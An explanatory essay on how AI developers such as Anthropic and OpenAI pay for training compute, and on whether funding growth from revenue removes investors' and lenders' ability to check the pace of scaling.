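# Self-financing AI development and the loss of outside budget checks on scaling

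## How AI companies pay for training, and what a budget check is

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train AI models by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, until the models perform well at tasks such as writing and programming. The computing power required, which the industry calls compute, is their largest expense, and each generation of models has needed far more of it than the last. For years the companies' sales covered only a small part of this expense. Investors, business partners and lenders paid the rest, and they could refuse to provide the money.

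A budget check is an outsider's power to refuse, cut or attach conditions to money that an AI developer needs to train larger models. By contrast, a self-financing developer pays for expanding its training with cash from its own business, without selling new shares or borrowing. Developers hope to become self-financing through a reinvestment loop, in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better models. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue began to cover a large part of its costs, while OpenAI still spent more than it earned.

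### Where the money comes from

Donations and research grants were enough at first. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A donor can restrict a gift to a purpose and can stop giving, but acquires no share of the company. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled studying how models improve with more computation and data when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which he called an academic grant budget. He and his colleagues forecast that models would keep improving at training costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Very few donors could pay for a billion-dollar training run, let alone a larger one the next year.

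Equity is money that investors pay for shares, and the company never has to repay it. In return, investors own part of whatever the company becomes worth, and they may bargain for votes, a board seat or regular access to the accounts. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round in May 2021, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $65 billion, more than 500 times as much, in a single round in May 2026. Once investors have paid, their leverage comes from the rights they bargained for and from the next round, since a company that expects to raise more money has a reason to keep them content.

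Some of the largest investors are also suppliers. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own very large data centres and rent out their capacity. They may support a developer with cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time on their machines. They may also invest cash, much of which returns to them when the developer rents their computers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the terms of Amazon's investment in Anthropic through Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, in this case non-voting ones. It also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and it offers a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. None of these terms depends on how capable or how safe the models are. Amazon gets a large customer for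 its chips and a stake in that customer's growth.

Such a partner can still become hard to do without. Close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 reportedly went to Microsoft, which was both an investor and its largest supplier of compute. A partner in that position can withhold compute as well as funding.

Lenders, by contrast, receive a fixed return and care mainly about repayment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how they protect themselves in one deal. Anthropic promised to lease a large stock of Google's AI chips for five years. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the lease payments. The chips are collateral, which the lenders can seize if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the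 equipment arrives, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the collateral's value.

Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from the sale, also agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic defaults. With that support, lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not support, partly because they would be last in line for repayment. Epoch AI found a similar arrangement behind five data centres for Anthropic, where lenders supplied about $15.2 billion and Google promised conditional support if the tenant failed to pay its rent. The lenders in these deals asked for a long contract, collateral and a guarantor with a longer record than Anthropic's. They considered the size of the next model only as a reason to expect rent payments.

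Revenue comes with the fewest conditions. Customers pay for a service and have no say in what the developer does with the profit, but they can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or terminate with little or no notice. A fall in demand would therefore shrink the training budget, but customers would leave because a rival was cheaper or better, and seldom because of their views on how fast AI should advance.

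### Serving, research and what the accounts measure

Developers split their compute between serving, also called inference, which means running finished models for customers, and research, which includes experiments and training. Serving costs rise with sales, while research spending depends largely on the developer's plans for the future. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so managers who need income can move chips from research to serving if there is enough demand.

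Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers. If outside funding stopped, a developer would probably cut research first, because it would lose its remaining revenue if it cut service to customers.

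Several measures describe whether such a company can fund itself, and it can be positive on one and negative on another. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business over the same period, including costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares. Operating cash flow is the cash the business itself brings in after paying its running costs. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending (purchases of long-lived assets such as chips and buildings).

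In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. However, Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company collected $3.93 billion in cash from operations over the same six months and spent $482 million on capital items, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Cash figures are therefore a better first guide than operating profit to whether a developer needs investors this year.

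Capital spending was that low because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers. Its largest obligations are compute commitments, contracts to buy or lease future computing capacity. Many must be paid whether or not the developer uses the capacity. Developers sign them partly to save money. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors it currently pays significantly more for compute under short-term deals than for comparable compute under multi-year ones. By November 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

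Some of these contracts are much more binding than others. Tully examined seven, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. But Cape Fear Advisors noted that either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Free cash flow excludes payments due in later years, so strong free cash flow now is weak evidence that a developer can manage without outside money later.

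### Profitable models in a company that loses money

Amodei has argued that ordinary accounts make the business look worse than it is. He gave a simplified example in an August 2025 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion training a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the next model.

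| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each finished model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's losses grow every year because it is always paying for something ten times larger. The arithmetic can be put in one line. Let C be last year's training cost, r the revenue a model earns per dollar of training, and g the factor by which training costs grow from one year to the next. The company's result this year is then

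C × (r − g).

In 2024 that is $100 million × (2 − 10), or −$800 million. The company breaks even when g equals r. A developer whose models earn back twice their cost can therefore double its training spending every year without outside money, and needs investors only to grow faster. In Amodei's example, revenue covers a fifth of each new training bill and investors cover the rest. If every investor had refused in 2024, the company could still have trained a $200 million model, so its training spending would have grown more slowly but would not have stopped growing.

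The example leaves out the cost of serving customers, which Amodei acknowledged but did not think changed the conclusion. Whether it does depends on how large that cost is. If serving took half of revenue, the first model would make no profit. At Anthropic the share has been smaller. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. At that rate a return of 2 falls to 1.7, and a company could still increase its training budget by 70% a year from its own income, before salaries and other costs.

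It is less certain that r stays at 2. The essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that customers must value each improvement enough to pay ten times as much in total as they paid for the previous model. If a free or cheap competitor catches up within six months, the expensive model may never earn back its cost. Amodei described two ways the pattern could end. Models might reach a size that nobody can exceed, so training costs would level off and the company would become very profitable. Or models might stop improving, and the company would take a one-time loss on the last big investment and return to its earlier scale.

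### How far revenue can replace outside money

In the weakest sense, a developer "pays for itself" when its revenue covers this year's costs, including research. It can then survive at its present size even if every investor stops funding it. With $2 billion of revenue, the company in Amodei's example could keep repeating its $1 billion training run, but it could not pay for the $10 billion one.

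A stronger claim, and the strict sense of self-financing, is that revenue also covers the growth in costs, so the developer can train next year's larger model from its own cash. In the terms used above, r is at least as large as g after serving and other expenses are paid. Whether this holds depends on how fast the company chooses to scale, since the same revenue may be ample for doubling compute each year but far too little for increasing it tenfold.

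The most demanding claim is that revenue would cover the company's signed commitments even if nobody would buy its shares or lend to it. The payments are largely fixed years ahead but future revenue is uncertain, so a developer could pass the growth test for several years and then fail this one in a single bad year. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

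Savings can delay a company's next budget check. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It could therefore have paid the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026 without raising more money. This is not self-financing, because most of the savings came from investors. They could have refused to provide the money, but they won't have another chance to limit spending this way until it runs out. The savings alone would not cover the company's commitments up to the end of 2030, which EconoTimes put at $451.6 billion.

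### What a budget check can do

The simplest budget check is for a funder to refuse the money. This works only when the developer cannot get it elsewhere. If one lender in ten declines, the others may cover the gap at a higher interest rate, and the developer would pay more to train a model of the same size.

A funder can also pay with conditions attached, as Anthropic's lenders did when they agreed to release their money in stages. Unlike a refusal, conditions can continue to bind the company after it receives the money. In principle, a funder could make the next instalment depend on a safety test, but the conditions in the deals described here concern deliveries, collateral and repayment.

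Finally, owners with enough votes can replace the managers who spend the money. Large funders do not always have those votes. Anthropic's business partners, for example, mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A developer with enough revenue to need no new money can ignore a funder's refusal and turn down new conditions, but its owners can still dismiss its managers if they have the votes. Revenue does improve the developer's bargaining position, because it no longer has to offer votes in exchange for cash.

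Views differ on whether spending revenue on training weakens the control that investors, boards and governments have over the growth of AI capabilities. One view is that the need for outside funding slows scaling, and that revenue removes this limit. Another is that little restraint is lost, because investors mostly push for speed; Amodei told Collison that if he proposed even a slight slowdown he would have "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". A third is that developers still depend on capital markets, because they have promised to pay for far more compute than their present revenue can cover.

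## The view that outside funding is a brake and revenue releases it

On this view, scaling, or training ever larger models, requires sums that grow so quickly that outside funders would at some point refuse to supply them or attach terms that slow the developer down. Once revenue replaces their money, funders can no longer limit the training budget by withholding it, and a restraint on AI capabilities disappears.

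Company accounts can show how fast costs grow and how much of them revenue covers, but not whether funders would ever have refused to pay, and the argument depends mostly on that. If investors would have paid for every model a developer wanted to train, then paying from revenue changes who earns the profit but not the pace of training. Refusals are also hard to observe, because executives who expect one may never ask, and a developer that stops needing money never finds out what its investors would have said.

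A shortage of capital can slow a developer. *Capital and Industry*, an investor's essay from mid-2025, attributes the lag of China's leading AI start-ups to this. The start-ups had each raised at most about a billion dollars while OpenAI was raising $40 billion, and Chinese venture funds had too little money to keep backing them. US limits on chip exports are another likely cause. But the funds' shortage of money was not an objection to larger models.

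The same essay quotes Amodei on taking money from the Gulf states, which he had long been wary of doing: "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." In that instance, the need for outside money led Anthropic's chief executive to funders he would have preferred to avoid, rather than restraining the company.

### Why managers prefer their own cash

The idea that companies escape scrutiny when they fund themselves is much older than the AI industry. Its best-known version is in Jensen (1986), *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. A later review, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, credits Jensen with changing how financial economists think about payments to shareholders.

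Jensen began with a conflict between managers and the shareholders they work for. Managers gain when a company grows because they control more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and they have more senior posts to offer their staff. They therefore have reasons to keep expanding the company after growth stops being profitable. Competition for customers usually discourages such waste, but Jensen thought this pressure was often weaker in activities that are new, as AI development is, or that earn unusually high returns.

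The remaining check is supervision by owners and markets. A company that pays its cash out to shareholders has to raise money again when it wants to build something, and investors then judge the plan and put a price on it. A company that keeps its cash avoids both their judgement and the risk that outside money will be expensive or unavailable.

Jensen called the money at issue "free cash flow", but he defined the term differently from accountants. He meant the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value, which is every project whose expected returns, discounted at the rate investors require, exceed its cost. "Surplus cash" is a less confusing name for it. Anthropic had free cash flow in the accountants' sense in the first half of 2026, but if it still had profitable training runs to spend the money on, none of it was surplus cash.

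Jensen treated fast-growing organisations with large and very profitable projects as a separate case. They have no surplus cash and must raise money from the markets regularly, which gives investors a chance to evaluate the managers and their plans. On this account, a young AI developer is among the better-supervised companies, and it loses that supervision when its income is enough to fund its plans.

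Frank Easterbrook had used a similar idea in *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends* (1984) to explain why many companies pay dividends and then raise new money from the market, although selling shares is expensive and shareholders owe tax on the dividends. He suggested that returning to the market makes this worthwhile, because a company that has paid out its cash must show its results and plans to investment bankers and new investors before it can build anything. Bankers and new investors can check this information more easily than thousands of scattered shareholders could.

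Goshen (1995), in *Shareholder Dividend Options*, accepted much of this but pointed out that managers set the dividend and can cut it when they like. Goshen reported that no US court in the previous hundred years had ordered a management-controlled listed company to raise the dividend on its common shares. Shareholders who want to make a self-financing company depend on outside capital again therefore get little help from the law.

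*Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* calculates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash instead of $160 billion. Their managers would have controlled the difference without any extra monitoring.

Self-financing is nevertheless normal for an established business. Goshen reported that US corporations paid for 74.7% of their new investment from their own cash flow between 1981 and 1991, and that listed companies sold additional shares on average only once every 18.5 years. A developer that depends on investors' money is unusual, and it becomes more like other large companies when it no longer needs that money.

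### What companies do with money they did not have to ask for

Jensen's main example was oil. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Demand then fell, leaving the industry with more reserves and refineries than it needed. The ten largest oil companies still had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. Their managers kept exploring for oil, although estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought unrelated businesses. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment.

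An example chosen to fit a theory is weak evidence. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer looked for something closer to an experiment in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (1994). A company's cash usually rises when its prospects improve, so it is hard to tell whether managers invest more because they have more money or because they have better projects. A lawsuit won over a discontinued product separates the two, because it brings in money without improving any project.

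The economists began with 110 companies that had won or lost awards in the early and mid-1980s. They dropped the losers, companies with incomplete records, and cases in which the award was small compared with income or might have changed the company's opportunities. Eleven companies remained. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equalled 22% of the company's assets.

Most of the eleven had poor prospects. Their median Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, was 0.52, a sign that investors expected further investment to earn little. Managers acting for shareholders should have returned the money. They mostly kept it:

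| Use of the award | Median company |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% of the award |
| Buying other companies | 101% |
| Increase in dividends | 0% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Additional long-term borrowing | 15% |

DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. After three years, the median company was worth $31 million less than it would have been if it had put its investment money into an account paying 10%.

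Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted above all to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge, but warned that eleven companies are too few to settle the matter. The sample also differs from today's AI developers in an important way, because those companies had bad projects, while investors value Anthropic far above its assets in the hope that the next models will be profitable. The motive may still carry over. Managers of an AI developer who fear falling behind would probably protect its independence by training a larger model, as the managers of a declining manufacturer did by buying something else.

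Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, tested the opposite case, a sudden loss of cash. He studied oil companies' subsidiaries outside the oil business in 1986, when the price of crude roughly halved. The companies cut investment in these subsidiaries significantly compared with the median in each industry. If the companies could have raised money freely, the drop in oil income should not have changed that investment. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

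Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, re-examined and rejected Lamont's claim that a division that depends on another division's income suffers when that income falls. Few of the companies behaved as if they were short of cash, and most had plenty. If Schnure is right, companies with enough money in the bank can keep investing through a bad year. With its large savings, Anthropic looks more like the companies Schnure described, at least until its compute commitments fall due.

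Some companies will pay heavy taxes to keep their earnings. In 1936 and 1937, the United States taxed profits that companies did not distribute. *Internal Finance and Investment* examines 273 listed manufacturers from those years, almost a quarter of which kept more than 40% of their earnings even though this put them in the highest bracket of the tax. Investment at these companies rose and fell with cash flow, even after allowing for their investment opportunities. Outside money was probably expensive for them, or hard to get.

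The closest comparison to the AI case is between companies that raise money from the market and companies that do not. Goshen cites a study in which William Baumol and colleagues estimated returns of 3.0% to 4.6% on retained earnings, against 14.5% to 20.8% on money from new shares. Other economists criticised the method, so Baumol's group divided the sample. Companies that issued more than trivial amounts of new shares earned 11.2% on their retained earnings, about the same as on outside money. Companies that issued hardly any earned about zero on theirs. Investor scrutiny may explain the gap, but a company with poor projects would also have had trouble selling shares.

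### Forecasts that cost would stop the growth of compute

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers calculated how soon the largest training runs would become too expensive for anyone to fund. The discussion began with *AI and Compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. They expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years because the largest runs then used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

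In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), Ryan Carey estimated that the same trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically. Hardware was getting cheaper much too slowly to offset the growth in compute, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser calculated that if the trend held, by 2026 a single training run would cost more than US GDP. They thought a slowdown might already have begun.

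They were right that the pace could not last. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, less than half the earlier rate. But the money did not run out. The one-gigawatt data-centre campuses due for completion in 2026 cost about $45 billion each, according to a reader's comment under *Capital and Industry*.

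A limit based on what funders will pay today changes once the models start to bring in revenue. *Capital and Industry* describes a version of the reinvestment loop in which customers attract investors, whose money then pays for stronger models. Revenue was therefore attracting outside money well before it could replace that money. Cost may still have slowed the growth of compute, since multiplying compute elevenfold every year would have meant raising far more money. Chip supply and construction times also slowed it, and these causes are hard to separate. There is better evidence that high prices spread the growth over a longer period than that any funder stopped it.

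### Why investors' power is worth measuring

Funders who never stop a developer may still influence what it does. A 2024 forum post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, argues that nobody knows how much influence they have and that safety strategies depend on the answer. Its author wrote it as part of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme.

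The post questions the common explanation that AI developers race because investors force executives to put profit before safety. Over decades, investors favour companies that seek profit, because the others fail or never get funded, but over months they often cannot stop a company from making a ruinous decision. The post's example is the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Investors might therefore shape a developer's general direction but have no say in whether it trains a particular dangerous model.

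Several plans for making AI safer assume that financial pressure can change what developers do. Warning investors about the dangers of advanced AI helps only if they can influence developers. Regulation that works through financial incentives needs managers who respond to those incentives. Some people hope that large funds will restrain an AI company to protect the rest of their portfolios, which requires the funds to have influence over the company. If executives do not depend on investors at all, investors could not stop them from using advanced AI to take political control or impose their own ideology.

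Investors can have influence beyond their legal rights. One reader replied that Microsoft seemed to have no formal control over OpenAI during its leadership crisis in November 2023, but could credibly threaten to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products. The reader added that future investors would look at how OpenAI had treated earlier ones. The post's author answered that AI companies might have removed themselves from investors' influence, and that ordinary intuitions about companies would then not apply to them.

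The post raises questions but contains no measurements. A useful measurement would require examples of decisions on which a developer and its funders disagreed, and outsiders rarely learn about these. An answer from 2024 also may not hold for a company with Anthropic's current revenue.

### States that do not need taxpayers

Political scientists have studied a similar change in how governments relate to the people who fund them. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who work and earn, and those citizens can demand something in return. Scholars call a government funded by oil a rentier state. It depends on oil fields and foreign buyers instead, and many scholars think it can safely ignore its citizens.

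Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that if AI systems do most of the valuable work, governments and companies will get their income from those systems instead of from people, and will lose much of their reason to educate, employ or listen to them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers and taxpayers. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would need its citizens less, and could drift away from their interests without anyone planning it.

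Neither work is mainly about investors, but the comparison extends easily to them. AI sales correspond to oil sales, and funders to taxpayers. In both cases, leaders who once had to ask for money now get it from buyers who want only the product.

The comparison between taxpayers and investors fails because the two groups bear different consequences. Taxpayers live under the government they fund and suffer when it behaves badly. Investors in an AI developer mainly want a return, and most of the people its models affect never funded it. Those people therefore don't lose a representative when investors lose influence. The comparison works better for workers and taxpayers, whose bargaining power would shrink if AI replaced their labour, regardless of how developers raised their money.

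Even for oil states, the evidence is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Natural Resources and Authoritarianism* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them. If AI companies are at all similar, much depends on the rules that bind a developer before the revenue arrives.

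### Whom the check protects

The main objection to treating outside funding as a brake on dangerous scaling is that the investors in Jensen's account are protecting themselves. They refuse projects that would waste their money, but a project can harm many other people without wasting any of it.

Easterbrook (1984), a supporter of market discipline, argued in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* that managers who need capital will offer audits, votes and outside directors, because investors pay less for shares in companies that do not. Easterbrook's conclusion that "what is optimal for the firms and investors is optimal for society" rested on the premise that these choices impose no costs on people outside the contracts. An AI model that helped criminals attack a hospital's computers would impose such costs.

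A little algebra shows what changes when a developer pays for itself. Suppose a training run costs K and should bring in R, both in present value. Outside funders pay if R is at least K. Managers who already have the cash may want the model for other reasons too, such as prestige, scientific ambition or fear of being overtaken. Let B be what those reasons are worth to them in money. They go ahead if R + B is at least K. Self-financing therefore adds only the runs for which

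K − B ≤ R < K.

Neither condition includes H, the harm to everyone else. Outside funders and self-financing managers would both go ahead with a run that costs $10 billion and should bring in $15 billion, even if it did $20 billion of harm to other people. If the run should bring in only $8 billion, funders would refuse, but managers who valued being first at $3 billion would go ahead with their own cash. The loss of the budget check matters when scaling looks unprofitable and managers want to do it anyway.

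Share prices in Jensen's period fit this account. Jensen cites a study in which oil companies' shares fell when the companies announced more exploration. Other industrial companies' shares rose when managers announced more investment, and the US securities regulator found much the same for research and development. Shares fell when investors expected the spending to lose money and rose otherwise. Some investors in AI have gone further and pressed developers to move faster.

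Google and Meta provide a rough test of this view because they could fund AI from advertising income, without outside investors. If needing outside money had slowed the start-ups much, the two companies should have pulled ahead. *Capital and Industry* instead describes the large technology companies' first response to ChatGPT as sluggish, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on investors, took market share. However, the large companies also had existing products to protect, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a start-up would do once it became rich.

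Investors do count harm that comes back to them through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If the developer has to bear a share s of the harm, outside investors will fund a run only if R − sH is at least K. They would refuse to fund the run that earns $15 billion and does $20 billion of harm once s passed 25%. Managers who were spending their own cash and valued being first at the same $3 billion would continue until s reached 40%. When s is between 25% and 40%, outside funders would therefore stop a harmful run that a self-financing company would carry out. This range is wider the more the managers want the model, and whether a real case falls within it depends largely on liability law.

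Funders may also withdraw for reasons unrelated to any model. A financial panic or a rise in interest rates would slow training at every developer that needed new money, while a self-financing developer could continue. This would restrain scaling, but haphazardly, because it would slow cautious developers as much as careless ones.

Raising money also forces a company to disclose things. Easterbrook noted that companies gave investors extensive information well before the law required it. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's compute contracts comes from the registration statement it filed to sell shares. A private company that never needed to sell shares could have kept most such contracts secret.

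## The view that investors push for speed, so little is lost

Many critics of the AI industry think investors make developers move faster. If they are right, a developer that funds itself escapes pressure to hurry and loses little outside restraint. Karpf (2026) warns in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* of harm from companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". A developer funded by revenue would not need to attract investor cash, but it would still have to win market share.

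Outside funders can speed up AI by paying for larger models that managers already want to build. They can also demand growth as a condition of their support. OpenAI's history contains examples of both. A self-financing company would avoid demands from funders, but it would probably build the larger models anyway and pay for them from revenue.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI raised roughly $135 million in donations in its years as a nonprofit, and one donor, co-founder Elon Musk, used his money to demand more speed. He thought OpenAI was falling hopelessly behind Google, sought control of a proposed for-profit company, and held back funding during the talks. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he emailed OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and they needed billions a year. OpenAI published these emails during a legal dispute with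 Musk, so it had reason to choose ones that suited it.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure suited it. The first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable organisation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. VentureBeat reported that they could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

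Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding promise to work without needing to make a financial return. It was already clear that more deals would follow. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called the $1 billion petty cash compared with what the company would need.

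The investors had leverage because OpenAI could not pay for its plans without them. They wanted a profit, and Microsoft also wanted a large customer and early access to the technology. They got all of this, but no control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had by then chosen its own pace, writing in its announcement that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". Outside money therefore sped up AI development in 2019 by making an existing plan affordable. If OpenAI had already had billions in revenue, it would probably have carried out the same plan sooner.

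### The return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Two days later the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. In September, Shear had said that AI development should slow to a small fraction of its current pace.

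Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Several investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

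The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, and Shear said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, so the episode was not a slowdown that investors defeated. But investors, though they had no vote, helped to reverse a decision by the only people with legal authority over the company's leadership. Directors who later considered slowing OpenAI down would have had good reason to expect the same response.

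Revenue would have removed only part of this pressure. Microsoft could still have offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for compute. The staff would still have owned shares whose value depended on growth.

### SoftBank's condition

OpenAI's investors made their demands most openly in the next two funding rounds. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on the condition that they could ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

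The investors wanted OpenAI to remove both the nonprofit's control and the cap on their returns. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that investors would receive ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI completed the change in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of the year.

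This condition did not concern the speed of training, but the cap had affected which projects were worth an investor's money. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. An investor would get back ten times the investment on average without a cap, but only the original amount with a cap of 100 times, which leaves no reason to take part. A project with a 10% chance of returning 50 times the investment is equally attractive with or without that cap. The cap therefore reduced investors' interest in projects with a small chance of producing enormously valuable AI, and removing it restored that interest.

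Of the three episodes, this one best supports the view that independence removes pressure. If OpenAI had earned the $20 billion that was at risk, it could have refused SoftBank's condition and kept the cap.

### Funders who wanted more caution

Some funders have pushed against speed, motivated more by safety than by profit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In 2019 OpenAI found commercial investors with far more money.

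In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, signed it. Musk also signed it, and he registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. The leading developers did not adopt the pause, and Anthropic raised $450 million from other investors two months later. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

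Tallinn could not take back the money he had already invested, and Anthropic could easily replace any further money he might have withheld. Funders need leverage to press for caution just as they do to press for speed, and safety-minded funders have usually had less of it. SoftBank's condition and the terms of Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not address safety. Commercial investors may have raised it in private conversations with chief executives, which leave no public record.

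### Investors who also sell the compute

A hyperscaler that invests in a developer can profit from the developer's growth both through the rising value of its stake and through its margin on the computing capacity the developer rents. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this removes a usual check on spending. A venture investor usually presses a start-up to spend less on computers, but an investor who owns the computers benefits when the start-up spends more.

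The effect on investment decisions is easy to calculate. An ordinary investor, as before, wants a training run's return, R, to cover its cost, K. Now suppose the developer spends a fraction f of the money on the investor's own computers, and the investor keeps a profit of m on each dollar of those sales. The investor recovers f × m × K whatever happens to the model, and will fund the run if

R ≥ K × (1 − f × m).

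Suppose a training run costs $10 billion, the developer spends 80% of that with the investor, and the investor's profit margin on those sales is 40%. The investor gets $3.2 billion back as profit, so it needs the run to return only $6.8 billion to break even. Managers who spent their own company's cash and valued being first at $3 billion would need the run to return $7 billion. Money from such an investor can therefore support more wasteful training than self-financing does.

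By February 2026, according to Grogan, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using internal models because Anthropic's shares had no public price. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic also has compute contracts with three of its investors, worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. If Amazon kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, its contract would earn it $33 billion, about four times what it had invested.

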